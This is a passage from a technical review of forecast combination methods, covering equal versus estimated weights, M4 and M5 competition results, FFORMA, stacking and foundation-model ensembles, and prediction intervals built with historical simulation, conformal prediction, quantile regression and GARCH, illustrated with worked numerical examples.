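A longer record reduces estimation error only if the best weights stay the same. Suppose the two forecasts in the example swap error variances after a structural break. A forecaster who had learned the old weights perfectly would still put 0.79 on the first forecast, and the error variance of the combination would rise from 0.966 to 1.22. The error variance of the equal average would stay at 1.03. As in bias correction, a shorter window adapts faster to drift but makes the estimates noisier.

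Instability also weakens the standard rule of dropping a forecast when another already contains all its useful information. Hendry and Clements (2004), whom Wang and colleagues cite, gave a counterexample in which the mean of the series shifts. After the shift, the forecast that looked redundant does better, and the one that used to dominate fails badly.

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute the puzzle to how researchers test for differences between equal and estimated weights. Researchers usually fit the models first and then estimate the weights. Frazier and colleagues prove that, with this two-step approach, the usual test statistic doesn't follow the normal distribution that researchers assume, and the test has little power to detect better weights. In one simulation, the true best weight on the first of two forecasts was 0.25, but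 a test of equal against estimated weights detected the difference in fewer than half of the trials at every sample size below 1,000.

The earlier pair shows how hard the comparison is. Even if the forecaster knew the optimal weights, the average difference in squared error would be 0.064, while the difference for a single forecast would have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The average would reach two standard errors only after about 250 test forecasts, which is more than 60 years of a quarterly series.

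Weak tests can explain why studies find no significant advantage for estimated weights, but not why equal weights often have the lower measured error. Estimation error and instability remain the more plausible causes of that. Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the models and the weights in one step, which removed the puzzle in their application to daily stock returns. This requires refitting the models, so someone who only receives finished forecasts can't do it.

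Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, suspect that published results make the simple average look better than it is. Researchers usually screen out poor forecasts before they compare combination methods, and the remaining forecasts are similar enough in quality that equal weights are close to optimal. Researchers also have little reason to emphasise the simple average when it does badly.

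### Combinations in the M competitions

The M competitions reduce this selective reporting because the organisers also publish results for methods that failed. In the first competition, which used 1,001 series, the organisers tested a simple average and a weighted average of forecasts. Both did well against the individual methods, and the simple average beat the weighted one.

*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The runner-up used a machine-learning algorithm to set different weights for each series. Wang and colleagues report that the median of four standard forecasting methods came sixth for point forecasts, and that an equal-weight average came third for the yearly series. These rankings show that even simple combinations can compete with elaborate methods, but they don't measure how much averaging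 itself added, because the entries also differed in their models.

The M5 winner, YeonJun Im, averaged six boosted-tree models for each series with equal weights. Im trained two versions of a model for each of the 10 stores, 30 pairs of store and category, and 70 pairs of store and department. One version used its own forecasts for earlier days as inputs for later days. This made 220 models, six of which covered each product in each store. In Im's tests, the versions that reused their own forecasts were more accurate on average but less stable, so Im kept both versions.

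The final error was 22.4% lower than that of the best benchmark. Anderer's second-placed entry and the third-placed entry, an average of 43 neural networks, also used equal weights. Makridakis and colleagues identify nine combinations among the leading entries, and at most two of them used unequal weights.

Most of the 22.4% improvement probably came from the tree models and their inputs, such as prices and promotions, because Ma and Fildes's single tree model did slightly better than Im's average on the same test period. Averaging may still have protected Im against choosing a bad model, which was a real risk in M5. Of the 5,507 teams, 672 submitted at least one set of forecasts that beat the best benchmark, but only 415 selected such a set as their final entry.

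The M5 benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers combined methods they had also scored separately. The combination of exponential smoothing and ARIMA was more accurate than either method alone.

### Averaging foundation models

Time-series foundation models are good candidates for averaging because a forecaster can run several without refitting any. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared several on 30 datasets. Two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model, did best on 20, and versions of Moirai did best on the other 10. That is a reason to average models rather than rely on one, although the study doesn't test averages.

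*Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) combined models with different architectures and tested the combination on three sales datasets not used to train them. The combination outperformed every base model. This is evidence for combining models, but it doesn't show that equal weights are best.

*REATS* (2026) shows that the results of combining forecasts depend on the pool of models. In a pool of foundation models, weights fitted on held-out data were the best conventional method, with an average squared error of 0.160. Language models that proposed a combination without special training did equally well. The second pool contained smaller networks, one of which had an average squared error of 1.67. There the plain average scored 0.317, worse than the best single network, while fitted weights scored 0.135. In such a pool, keeping the weight on the bad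 network small matters much more than error in estimating the weights.

*REATS* also trained a language model to combine the smaller networks and then applied it to foundation models that weren't used in its training. The combined forecasts had a squared error 7.8% lower than that of the best conventional method. *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025) ranks the available foundation models for each new task by expected accuracy and averages the forecasts of only the top few.

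### When an average loses

For two unbiased forecasts, the equal average beats the better one only if the ratio of their error standard deviations is below

√(3 + ρ²) − ρ,

where ρ is the correlation of the errors. The limit is 1.73 for uncorrelated errors, 1.17 when ρ is 0.7 and 1.05 when ρ is 0.9. The pair in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.2, just over its limit of 1.17. When errors are highly correlated, even a slightly worse forecast can spoil the average.

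Qian and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, the forecasts contain different information, and a combination can beat all of them. In the second, one forecast is already about as good as possible, and a combination can at most match it. In their example, one forecast uses the right predictor and the other ignores it, so the average includes only half of the predictor's effect. If the predictor accounts for half of the variance of the outcome, the average has a mean squared error 25% above that of the forecast that uses it.

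Ignoring constants, finding the best combination of *K* forecasts over *T* periods unavoidably adds *K* log(1 + *T*/*K*)/*T* to the forecast error, while matching the best single forecast adds log(*K*)/*T*. With 10 forecasts and 200 periods, the first is about 13 times the second. Qian and colleagues therefore treat the simple average as one more candidate alongside the individual forecasts and the fitted combinations. An algorithm then shifts weight towards whichever candidates have been most accurate.

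Near-copies of a forecast cause a different problem, because an equal-weight average gives too much weight to the errors they share. If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors of variance 1, their average has an error variance of 0.5. Adding eight copies of the first forecast raises the error variance of the average to 0.82. Near-copies can easily enter the pool when a company runs several versions of the same model.

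Elliott and Liao prove that this kind of structure is the worst case for equal weights when forecasters are equally accurate and neither correlations nor weights are negative. The best response is to drop the near-copies and average the rest. They simulated a method that looks for the subset whose average did best in the past. The table shows mean squared errors for eight forecasts, with 100 past periods for estimation. Every figure includes 1.00 for unforeseeable shocks.

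| Pool | True optimal weights | Estimated optimal weights | Equal weights | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 distinct forecasts, 6 near-copies of one another | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| 7 distinct forecasts, 1 redundant | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

Searching for a subset recovered most of the possible gain in the first pool. In the second pool, where there was little to gain, the search picked some subsets by luck and did worse than the plain average.

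The third danger is that one poor forecast can make the average worse than the other forecasts in it. Four forecasts with error variance 1 and error correlation 0.6 have an average with error variance 0.70. Adding a fifth forecast with an independent error of variance 25 raises this to 1.45, which is worse than any of the original four. Weights inversely proportional to error variance would give the fifth forecast only about 1%, so they are a reasonable precaution when the quality of the pool is unknown.

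### Medians and trimming

A forecaster without a record of past errors can still limit the effect of a bad forecast by taking the median. Suppose five models forecast 200, 210, 215, 224 and 500 units. The mean is about 270, above four of the five forecasts, but the median is 215. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, which gives 216. A winsorised mean replaces each extreme with its nearest neighbour, so 200 becomes 210 and 500 becomes 224, and then averages all five, which gives 217.

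The median uses less of the information in a good pool than the mean does. For five independent, normally distributed errors, its variance is 43% higher than that of the mean. The gap is much smaller when errors are correlated, because the shared part of the error affects all these methods equally. With a correlation of 0.6, the error variance is 0.68 for the mean, 0.69 for the trimmed mean and 0.71 for the median. Protecting against a wild forecast therefore raises the error variance by about 5% at most, and the trimmed mean provides some of that protection with an increase of less than 2%.

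Published comparisons don't clearly favour the mean or the median. Galton analysed 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a 1906 competition and recommended the median, which was within nine pounds of the truth, although the mean was also very close. Among the later studies that Wang and colleagues review, one found no significant difference, one favoured the mean and one favoured the median. Another found trimmed and winsorised means most attractive when the forecasts varied widely. That fits the calculation, since the median's resistance to outliers helps little when a pool has none.

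None of these methods deals with near-copies. If three of five forecasts are nearly identical, the median always lies within or next to that group, and trimming tends to discard the two forecasts that differ. Past errors can reveal near-copies. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), as described by Wang and colleagues, apply two screens before averaging. The first removes models that are less accurate than a simple seasonal benchmark, and the second excludes pairs of models with highly correlated errors. Both screens require a record of past errors, but the remaining forecasts still get equal weights.

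## Learning weights from the features of a series

A single series rarely has enough past errors to estimate good weights. A retailer with thousands of series can pool their records and learn, for example, that one method does well on strongly seasonal products and another on products with little pattern. Forecasters call this meta-learning. A model trained on many series sets the weights for a new one from its features, which are numbers that describe its history, such as the strength of its trend.

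Early systems used rules written by people. According to Wang and colleagues, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) wrote 99 rules that used 18 features of a series to combine forecasts from four statistical methods. Later systems learn the rules from recorded forecast errors.

### What it is worth to know the type of series

Suppose 60% of a retailer's products are seasonal. Method A has a mean squared error of 90 on these products, and method B has 110. The figures are reversed for the other 40%. Both methods are unbiased, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the mean squared error over all products, first if the retailer always knows a product's type and then if the features identify the type correctly 80% of the time.

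| Rule | Type always known | Type right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Method A for every product | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| The method that suits the type | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| Equal average of A and B | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Best weights for the type | 87.3 | 88.9 |

The equal average does slightly better than a perfect choice of method, because the errors of A and B partly cancel. Knowing the type helps only if the retailer uses it to adjust the weights. If the type is certain, the weights become about 0.75 and 0.25, and the error is only 2.7% lower than with equal weights. With imperfect features, the gain falls to 1%.

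Features help more when the methods' errors differ more. With errors of 60 and 140 instead of 90 and 110, always choosing the better method would give an error of 60, compared with 87 for the equal average.

### FFORMA step by step

The best-known system of this kind is FFORMA, short for feature-based forecast model averaging, which came second for point forecasts in M4. Its pool has nine standard methods: ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, a small neural network, two methods that model seasonal patterns in more detail, a random walk with drift, and two naive forecasts that repeat the last value or the last value from the same season. Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, describes the procedure:

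1. Remove the end of each M4 series, to stand in for the unknown future.
2. Compute 42 features from the part that remains.
3. Fit the nine methods to the same part, forecast the removed stretch and record each method's error, measured by OWA.
4. Train boosted trees that turn the features into nine weights, choosing the trees that give the lowest weighted error over all series.
5. Compute the features and the nine forecasts again from the full series, get the weights from the trees, and average the forecasts.

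Most of the features measure familiar properties. To get the strength of the trend, FFORMA splits a series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, and calculates

trend strength = max(0, 1 − variance of the remainder / variance of the series without its seasonal pattern).

Trend strength is one minus the variance of the remainder divided by the variance of the series without its seasonal pattern. If these variances are 20 and 100, the trend strength is 0.8. Seasonal strength has a similar formula. Other features include the correlation between neighbouring values, the length of the series, how often it crosses its median, and its spectral entropy, which is high when the series has little regular pattern to forecast.

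The trees produce a score *s* for each method, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Three methods with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1 get weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. If they forecast 200, 224 and 260 units, the combined forecast is 213 units.

Each series supplies one training example, so M4 supplied 100,000. This lets FFORMA use 42 features and flexible trees, whereas weights fitted to one series may have to rely on a few dozen past errors. The setting was also unusually favourable because FFORMA trained its trees on slightly shortened versions of the same series it later had to forecast, so the training data were very similar to the target.

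### Training that favours a single method

In step 4, the trees minimise

loss = Σ wᵢ × OWAᵢ,

where OWAᵢ is the recorded error of method *i*. This is the weighted average of the methods' errors, which differs from the error of the weighted forecast. If two methods are equally accurate on some type of series, the loss is the same however the trees divide the weight between them, although an equal split would halve the error variance if the errors were uncorrelated. If one method is slightly better, the loss is lowest when that method gets all the weight. For the retailer's seasonal products, this would mean using method A alone, with an error of 90 instead of the attainable 87.3.

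Montero-Manso chose this approach because the weights can easily be read as probabilities of picking each method and are less prone to overfitting than an unrestricted combination. For absolute error, the combined forecast's error also can't exceed the weighted average of its members' errors, so reducing the loss lowers an upper bound on the final error. In practice the weights stay at least somewhat spread out, because the softmax never reaches zero and Montero-Manso stopped after 94 rounds of trees. The chosen settings were slightly less accurate in cross-validation than the best ones, but they constrained the trees more.

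### The median of four methods

The sixth-placed M4 entry, described in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020), took the median of four methods' forecasts without learning weights. The methods were exponential smoothing, complex exponential smoothing (a variant that allows nonlinear trends), ARIMA, and a version of Theta tuned to each series. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so the entry dropped the highest and lowest forecast at every step.

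The table shows how much the error of each method alone, and of the plain mean of the four, exceeded the error of the median. The measure is sMAPE, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | +12.3% | +5.1% | +5.2% | +5.5% | +4.5% | +10.5% |
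| Complex exponential smoothing | +10.8% | +8.0% | +6.7% | +21.4% | +2.1% | +124.2% |
| ARIMA | +11.0% | +6.5% | +4.6% | +0.7% | +7.1% | +4.3% |
| Theta | +0.1% | +3.0% | +3.6% | +14.6% | +2.2% | +6.2% |
| Mean of the four | +0.9% | +0.7% | −0.3% | +1.5% | +0.8% | +16.0% |

The best method clearly depends on the kind of series. Theta almost matches the median on yearly series but is 14.6% worse on weekly ones, where ARIMA is within 1%. Even a feature as crude as the frequency of the data therefore predicts relative error. Yet someone who had known in advance which of the four methods would be most accurate at each frequency, and had used only that one, would still have done worse than the median every time. On M4's other error measure, MASE, this perfect foresight would have beaten the median only on yearly series, by 0.2%, and on hourly series, by 3.9%. (MASE, the mean absolute scaled error,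 divides the absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the past data.)

The median protects against the failure of one method. In the hourly column, complex exponential smoothing failed badly, but the mean still gave it a quarter of the weight. Over all 100,000 series, the mean and the median were almost equally accurate, differing by 0.3% in sMAPE and not at all in MASE.

### What the learned weights added

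In the final M4 ranking, FFORMA had an OWA of 0.838 and the median of four forecasts had 0.848. The organisers' combination benchmark, an equal average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, had 0.898. FFORMA improved on the benchmark by 6.7%, and the median improved on it by 5.6% without any training across series. The winning entry, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had an OWA of 0.821.

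The remaining 1.2% gap between FFORMA and the median doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two entries combined different methods. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) report that FFORMA also outperformed a simple combination. That comparison tests learned weights more directly, but the simple combination may be easy to beat, because three of the nine methods in FFORMA's pool are very crude and an equal average would give them a third of the weight. Much of the benefit of learning could then come from giving weak methods less weight, which a forecaster could also do by leaving them out.

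A better pool of methods or better features might increase the gain. Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, generated the features with software rather than choosing them by hand, and used a more diverse set of methods. Their system significantly outperformed FFORMA on M4 data, but because they changed both the features and the methods, the result doesn't show how much the features contributed. Wang and colleagues cite another system whose features measure only how much the candidate forecasts differ from one another. It did about as well as the top M4 entries, which suggests that the 42 features describing a series' history aren't necessary.

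Whether a gain of about 1% is worthwhile depends partly on computing time. Petropoulos and Svetunkov note that large retailers may need close to a million forecasts a day. On their laptop, the median of four methods took 3.3 seconds for a monthly series of 15 years, compared with 0.7 seconds for exponential smoothing alone. A million such forecasts would take that laptop 38 days, so a retailer would have to spread them over many machines. FFORMA fits nine methods to each series, and fits them twice if it has to train its trees.

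### Stacking

Stacking also learns how to combine forecasts, but its second-level model takes the forecasts as inputs, whereas FFORMA's trees take features of each series' history. The simplest form of stacking regresses past outcomes on past forecasts, as Granger and Ramanathan did. Wang and colleagues point out that fitting a separate regression for each series requires long series and a lot of computation. Training one second-level model on many series avoids this, but a basic linear version then gives every series the same weights, whatever its features.

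In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) compared 33 ways of combining 11 models on 50 datasets containing about 90,000 series. The models included statistical methods, neural networks, boosted trees and one foundation model, Chronos-Bolt. They collected training data for the second level by running a rolling-origin test over the last five windows before the test period, each as long as the forecast horizon.

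The table shows average errors relative to the median of all 11 forecasts. The quantile loss is a scaled pinball loss at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Way of combining | Quantile loss | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the model with the lowest past error | +0.1% | +2.6% |
| Weights based on each model's past error | −3.7% | −1.1% |
| Greedy selection | −4.8% | −2.5% |
| Linear stacking | −5.3% | −2.5% |
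| Nonlinear stacking | +1.1% | +3.3% |
| Multi-layer stacking | −5.5% | −4.6% |

Greedy selection builds an average by repeatedly adding whichever model most reduces the average's error on past data. A model can be added more than once, and one chosen in four of ten rounds gets a weight of 0.4. Nonlinear stacking can produce forecasts that are not weighted averages of the original forecasts. Multi-layer stacking trains 14 stackers and combines their outputs by greedy selection. For point forecasts, multi-layer stacking typically added 443 seconds of training, compared with 5 seconds for linear stacking.

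Nonlinear stacking and selecting a single model were less accurate than the plain median on both measures, though selection nearly matched it on quantile loss. Selection had the lowest MASE of the eight approaches on 8 of the 50 datasets, one more than the median, so its bad choices must have added more error than its good ones removed. It worked best when it used only the most recent of the five stretches, and Bosch and colleagues suggest that older results are a poorer guide to the test period.

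Linear stacking can succeed here despite the forecast combination puzzle because these datasets are much larger than the ones that gave rise to the puzzle. They contain 1,800 series on average, each with five past stretches. If the resulting 9,000 past errors were independent, estimating weights for 11 models would add only about 0.1% to the error variance. The true increase is larger because errors within a dataset are related and many datasets are smaller than the average. The table slightly overstates the performance of linear stacking, since Bosch and colleagues tried 18 linear versions and it shows the one with the best average rank on the test data.

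### Weighting a foundation model

Chronos-Bolt was the strongest single model in this pool. With the full pool, selecting one model was 0.1% worse than the median on quantile loss. When Bosch and colleagues removed Chronos-Bolt and four other strong models, selection was 5.8% worse, while multi-layer stacking still beat the median by 5.3%. Choosing the past winner therefore does little harm if one foundation model leads on most datasets, but among models of similar quality it gives up the benefit of averaging for little in return.

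The datasets come from the papers that introduced the foundation models Chronos and Moirai, so some may overlap with Chronos-Bolt's pretraining data. If so, the weight learned for Chronos-Bolt would be too high for series outside that data.

Bosch and colleagues learned separate combinations for each dataset and left feature-based weights like FFORMA's to future work. *One-Embedding-Fits-All* is closer to that idea because it ranks foundation models separately for each new task. Such a ranking can help only if the models' relative accuracy varies predictably from task to task. Large foundation models trained on similar data may show less such variation than ARIMA and Theta do.

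### A hypernetwork in M6

A system can also learn its own description of each series instead of computing features from a fixed list. Staněk (2024), in *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*, did this for the M6 competition with a hypernetwork, a neural network that sets the parameters of another network. The method produces forecasts directly rather than combining existing ones, but it addresses the same question of how similarly to treat different series.

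The main network turned 81 inputs, such as past returns and volatility, into probabilities for the five return groups. The hypernetwork adjusted the main network's last layer using one number per asset, learned in training. Staněk trained the system on the 100 competition assets and 900 others. It first learned a common model from all 1,000 assets, and then the differences between them.

The entry came fourth in forecasting, with a ranked probability score of 0.15689, which is 1.9% better than giving every group a probability of 0.2. Most of the improvement came from training on all assets together. Adapting to single assets contributed less, apparently because the assets were quite similar. The forecasts were informative about which assets would move a lot, but hardly at all about the direction. Staněk also warns that a ranking based on one year of results depends a good deal on luck.

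M4 series gave the adaptation more to work with. Here Staněk used a linear regression on past values, with two learned numbers θ₁ and θ₂ for each series:

coefficients = common coefficients + θ₁ × first pattern + θ₂ × second pattern.

For monthly series, the two patterns mainly controlled a series' persistence and seasonality, so the system learned, without being given them, properties that FFORMA measures explicitly. The table compares the system's MASE with that of a single regression for all series, and with that of separate regressions for clusters of series with similar trend, seasonality, autocorrelation and entropy. The cluster column shows the MASE for the number of clusters that performed best among those tried, chosen after the results were known.

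| Series | One regression for all | Regressions by feature cluster | Two learned numbers per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3.059 | 2.990 | 4.050 |
| Quarterly | 1.222 | 1.197 | 1.133 |
| Monthly | 0.957 | 0.930 | 0.911 |
| Weekly | 2.275 | 2.179 | 2.104 |

The numbers learned for each series cut the error by 5% to 7.5% on quarterly, monthly and weekly series but raised it by 32% on yearly ones. Staněk thinks overfitting is the likely cause, since even two numbers per series can be too many. A penalty that pulls the numbers towards zero would bring the forecasts closer to those of the common regression, much as shrinkage brings estimated weights closer to equality. Clustering worked better than the learned numbers on yearly series because each regression was still fitted to many series. Four clusters lowered the error by 2%, but 1,024 clusters raised it by 16%.

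### Training series that resemble the new ones

Learned weights can fail even with plenty of training data if the data are of the wrong kind. Wang and colleagues report that Gastinger and colleagues (2021) tested many ways of combining forecasts on series from M3, M4, M5 and an American database of economic statistics. The best method differed from one source to another, and simple averages improved accuracy more on average than complex schemes. Gastinger and colleagues therefore added another layer of meta-learning, which uses the features of a new dataset to pick a promising set of combination methods.

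M4 is a poor match for much business data. Its organisers excluded intermittent series, in which many periods have no sales. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, examined six competitions in which companies supplied real forecasting problems, mostly about retail sales. In four of the six, more than 98% of the series were intermittent to some degree. Most of the datasets also had higher entropy than M4.

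For series unlike those in M4, the weights from trees trained on M4 would be guesses. Wang and colleagues mention simulated series as a way to fill gaps in the training data, but the simulation has to reproduce whatever makes one method better than another. A retailer with thousands of products can hold out the last weeks of its own sales and train on those, if the pool includes methods suited to intermittent demand. With only a few dozen series, taking the median of several good methods' forecasts is safer than learning weights.

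## Building and widening prediction intervals from past errors

A better point forecast still doesn't tell the shop's manager how much stock to hold in case sales are unusually high. Forecasting software usually supplies a range with a formula:

point forecast ± z × standard error.

The standard error comes from the fitted model, and *z* comes from the normal distribution and is 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval. These intervals are often too narrow. Forecasters can use past errors to work out how much wider the intervals need to be, or to build intervals without the formula.

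### How much the formula leaves out

*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives five possible reasons why prediction intervals tend to be too narrow. The errors may not be normally distributed, the model may need forecast inputs, the model may be wrong, its parameters are estimates, and the underlying process may change. Standard intervals typically allow for only one of five sources of error, according to *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016).

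Error in estimating the parameters usually matters least, because its effect shrinks as the series gets longer. Choosing the wrong model can matter far more. Chatfield describes a comparison of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Uncertainty about the future given the selected model made up only about 20% of the overall variance, so an interval that allowed for all of it would have been about 2.2 times as wide. Intervals from flexible models can also be too narrow. When neural networks forecast a well-known series of airline passengers, their errors on new data had about twice the standard deviation of their residuals. A 95% interval based on the residuals would then cover only 67% of outcomes.

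Prediction intervals in the M competitions were often too narrow. For the 1,001 series of the first competition, *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* reports that coverage was close to the stated level in model fitting, but that far more outcomes fell outside the intervals in forecasting. This held for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing actually covered between 71% and 87% of outcomes. If errors are normal, those intervals would have to be roughly 30% to 85% wider to reach 95% coverage.

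On the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, 95% intervals from standard software contained 90% of outcomes with exponential smoothing and 88% with ARIMA. Using resampled residuals instead of a normal distribution lowered coverage to 88% and 86% respectively, because resampling does not enlarge residuals that are too small.

Coverage also depends on the type of series. Figures in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) imply that Theta's 90% intervals covered 82% to 85% of outcomes in three categories of M3 series. ARIMA's intervals covered 90% in one category but 76% in another, where 15% of outcomes fell below the interval and 9% above it.

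The two most accurate entries in M4 did better, estimating uncertainty very precisely, and the organisers wrote in *The M4 Competition* that they knew of no earlier methods that had done so. Card, the entry that calibrated an average of two simple forecasts, withheld the end of each series and set its interval widths to aim for 90% coverage there. In the competition, its coverage was within 0.7 percentage points of that target overall, but 4.8 points off on hourly series.

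### Two intervals from nine errors

Suppose the shop has kept its one-month forecasts since September.

| Month | Forecast | Sales | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 150 | 154 | +4 |
| October | 140 | 132 | −8 |
| November | 200 | 210 | +10 |
| December | 260 | 244 | −16 |
| January | 160 | 148 | −12 |
| February | 240 | 262 | +22 |
| March | 170 | 168 | −2 |
| April | 210 | 224 | +14 |
| May | 190 | 196 | +6 |

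Historical simulation adds quantiles of these errors to the June forecast of 200:

forecast of quantile p = point forecast + quantile p of the past errors.

The nine errors range from −16 to +22 and divide the number line into ten gaps, counting the two open ends. If the next error is equally likely to fall in any gap, it has a 10% chance of being below −16 and a 10% chance of being above +22. Adding these two limits to the forecast of 200 gives an 80% interval from 184 to 222. The median error is +4, so the median of the predictive distribution moves to 204, which corrects some bias.

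The method's name comes from financial risk management in the 1990s, but Chatfield traces the idea to Williams and Goodman, who in 1971 forecast the number of business telephone lines in service. They refitted their model each time a month was added, collected the errors and used their percentiles to set the prediction intervals. The errors looked more like a skewed gamma distribution than a normal one. The results were promising, but few forecasters took up the method, presumably because the computers of the time were too slow.

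Conformal prediction, in its simplest form, uses the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs. The sizes, in order, are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 22. For an 80% interval the shop takes the eighth smallest, 16, which gives 184 to 216. This interval is six units narrower than the one from historical simulation, but it is always symmetric around the point forecast. If large errors are mostly positive, most misses will be above the interval. Zaborowski and colleagues point out that turning such intervals into a full set of quantiles requires the extra assumption that the errors are symmetric.

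### The conformal guarantee

The attraction of conformal prediction is a guarantee that holds for any forecasting model and any error distribution. Take *n* past errors from data that the model was not fitted to. For a target miss rate α, let *k* be (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and use the *k*-th smallest absolute error as the half-width. If the past errors and the new one are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, then

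1 − α ≤ probability that the interval contains the outcome ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit also requires that no two errors have the same size. The proof uses the new error's rank when it and the nine past errors are ordered from smallest to largest. All ten ranks are equally likely, and the shop's interval fails only if the new error ranks ninth or tenth, so the coverage is exactly 80%.

High coverage requires a long record of past errors. With nine errors, no finite interval can be guaranteed to cover more than 90%. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors, and a 99% interval at least 99.

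The guaranteed probability is an average over all the calibration samples the shop might have had. With nine independent errors, the true coverage of the interval the shop gets varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 99 errors, the standard deviation falls to 4 points.

Coverage is also an average over all kinds of months. If a third of months have promotions, an interval can cover 95% of ordinary months and only 50% of promotion months and still reach 80% overall. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) found on real data that the coverage of ordinary 90% conformal intervals within subgroups was often far above or below 90%. Calibrating each group separately, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, kept coverage centred on 90%. But it divides the calibration sample, and with only three errors in a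 group, a finite interval can't guarantee more than 75% coverage.

The conformal guarantee holds for any error distribution, but it doesn't make the intervals better when a simple distribution already fits. Simulations for the software package *pintervals* (2026) split the data randomly into calibration and test sets, which made the errors exchangeable. Conformal 90% intervals covered 89.9% of outcomes, compared with 90.7% for intervals that assumed normal errors and 89.8% for bootstrap intervals.

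### Quantile regression and several forecasts

Historical simulation and simple conformal prediction give every forecast an interval of the same width. The shop's errors tend to be larger when its forecasts are higher, so one width is probably too much for a quiet month and too little for a busy one. Quantile regression fits a separate line for each quantile,

forecast of quantile p = b₀ + b₁ × point forecast,

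and chooses the two coefficients that minimise the pinball loss on past data. For the nine months, the line for the 0.9 quantile is 1.2*f* − 26 and the line for the 0.1 quantile is 0.96*f* − 5.6, where *f* is the forecast. At a forecast of 150, the 80% interval is 16 units wide. At 200 it runs from 186 to 214, and at 260 it is 42 units wide.

These lines fit the past too closely. Each passes through two of the nine points, and all nine points lie on or between the lines, but a new month would fall there only about 60% of the time. If the lines were fitted to ten exchangeable months, they would pass through four of them, and each of those four would fall outside lines fitted to the other nine. The new month is equally likely to be any of the ten, so it has about a 40% chance of falling outside. The shortfall in coverage is severe with nine past errors but becomes small with hundreds.

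Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed in 2019, corrects the coverage using data held back from the fit. For each held-back month, the forecaster measures how far sales were outside the fitted interval, counting the distance as negative if they were inside. Both limits then move outward by the *k*-th smallest distance, with *k* chosen as before. If the shop had nine further months and the eighth smallest distance was 5 units, the June interval would become 181 to 219. This restores the guarantee of 80% average coverage but makes the interval 36% wider. When the original interval is too wide, the *k*-th smallest distance is negative and the correction narrows the interval.

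The same 5-unit adjustment would widen the interval for a forecast of 150 by 64%, although that interval may not have been too narrow. The held-back months also cannot be used to fit the lines, which matters when the record is short. The guarantee still depends on exchangeability.

Quantile regression can also take several point forecasts at once:

forecast of quantile p = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₘfₘ.

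Nowotarski and Weron introduced this as quantile regression averaging. It resembles the regression Granger and Ramanathan used to combine point forecasts, but it minimizes pinball loss instead of squared error, so a forecast can have different weights in the lower and upper tails. Zaborowski and colleagues note that forecasters used it successfully in the 2014 energy competition, and it has since become widespread in energy forecasting.

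Hourly electricity prices suit quantile regression well because a year of data gives 365 past outcomes for each hour of the day, whereas a monthly series needs 30 years to reach 360. Even so, using five forecasts to predict the competition's 99 quantile levels requires 594 coefficients. Using the average of the five forecasts as the only predictor reduces this to 198. The extreme levels remain hard to estimate, since only three or four of 365 outcomes should exceed the 0.99 quantile. Separately fitted lines can also cross, which would put the predicted 0.8 quantile above the 0.9 quantile for some forecasts. The usual remedy is to sort the predicted quantiles.

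### When the order of the errors matters

Exchangeability means that the dates of the errors carry no information, but in a time series they often do. Large errors tend to follow other large errors, bias drifts, and a structural break changes the distribution of the errors. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation doubles after a break, an 80% interval built from the old errors covers only 48% of new outcomes. If instead their mean shifts by one standard deviation and the spread stays the same, coverage falls to 60%. Even if an interval has the right coverage over many years, its misses may come in runs, at the times when the manager most needs a reliable range.

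GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility in financial markets, makes the width depend on recent errors. In its common form,

next variance = c + a × (latest error)² + b × latest variance.

Nine errors are far too few to estimate this model, so suppose *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.6 and the long-run variance is 158, the sample variance of the shop's errors. The constant *c* is then 0.2 × 158, or 31.6. If the latest variance was also 158, May's error of +6 lowers June's variance to 134, and the 80% interval for June is 185 to 215. An error of +30 would have raised the variance to 306 and given an interval of 178 to 222.

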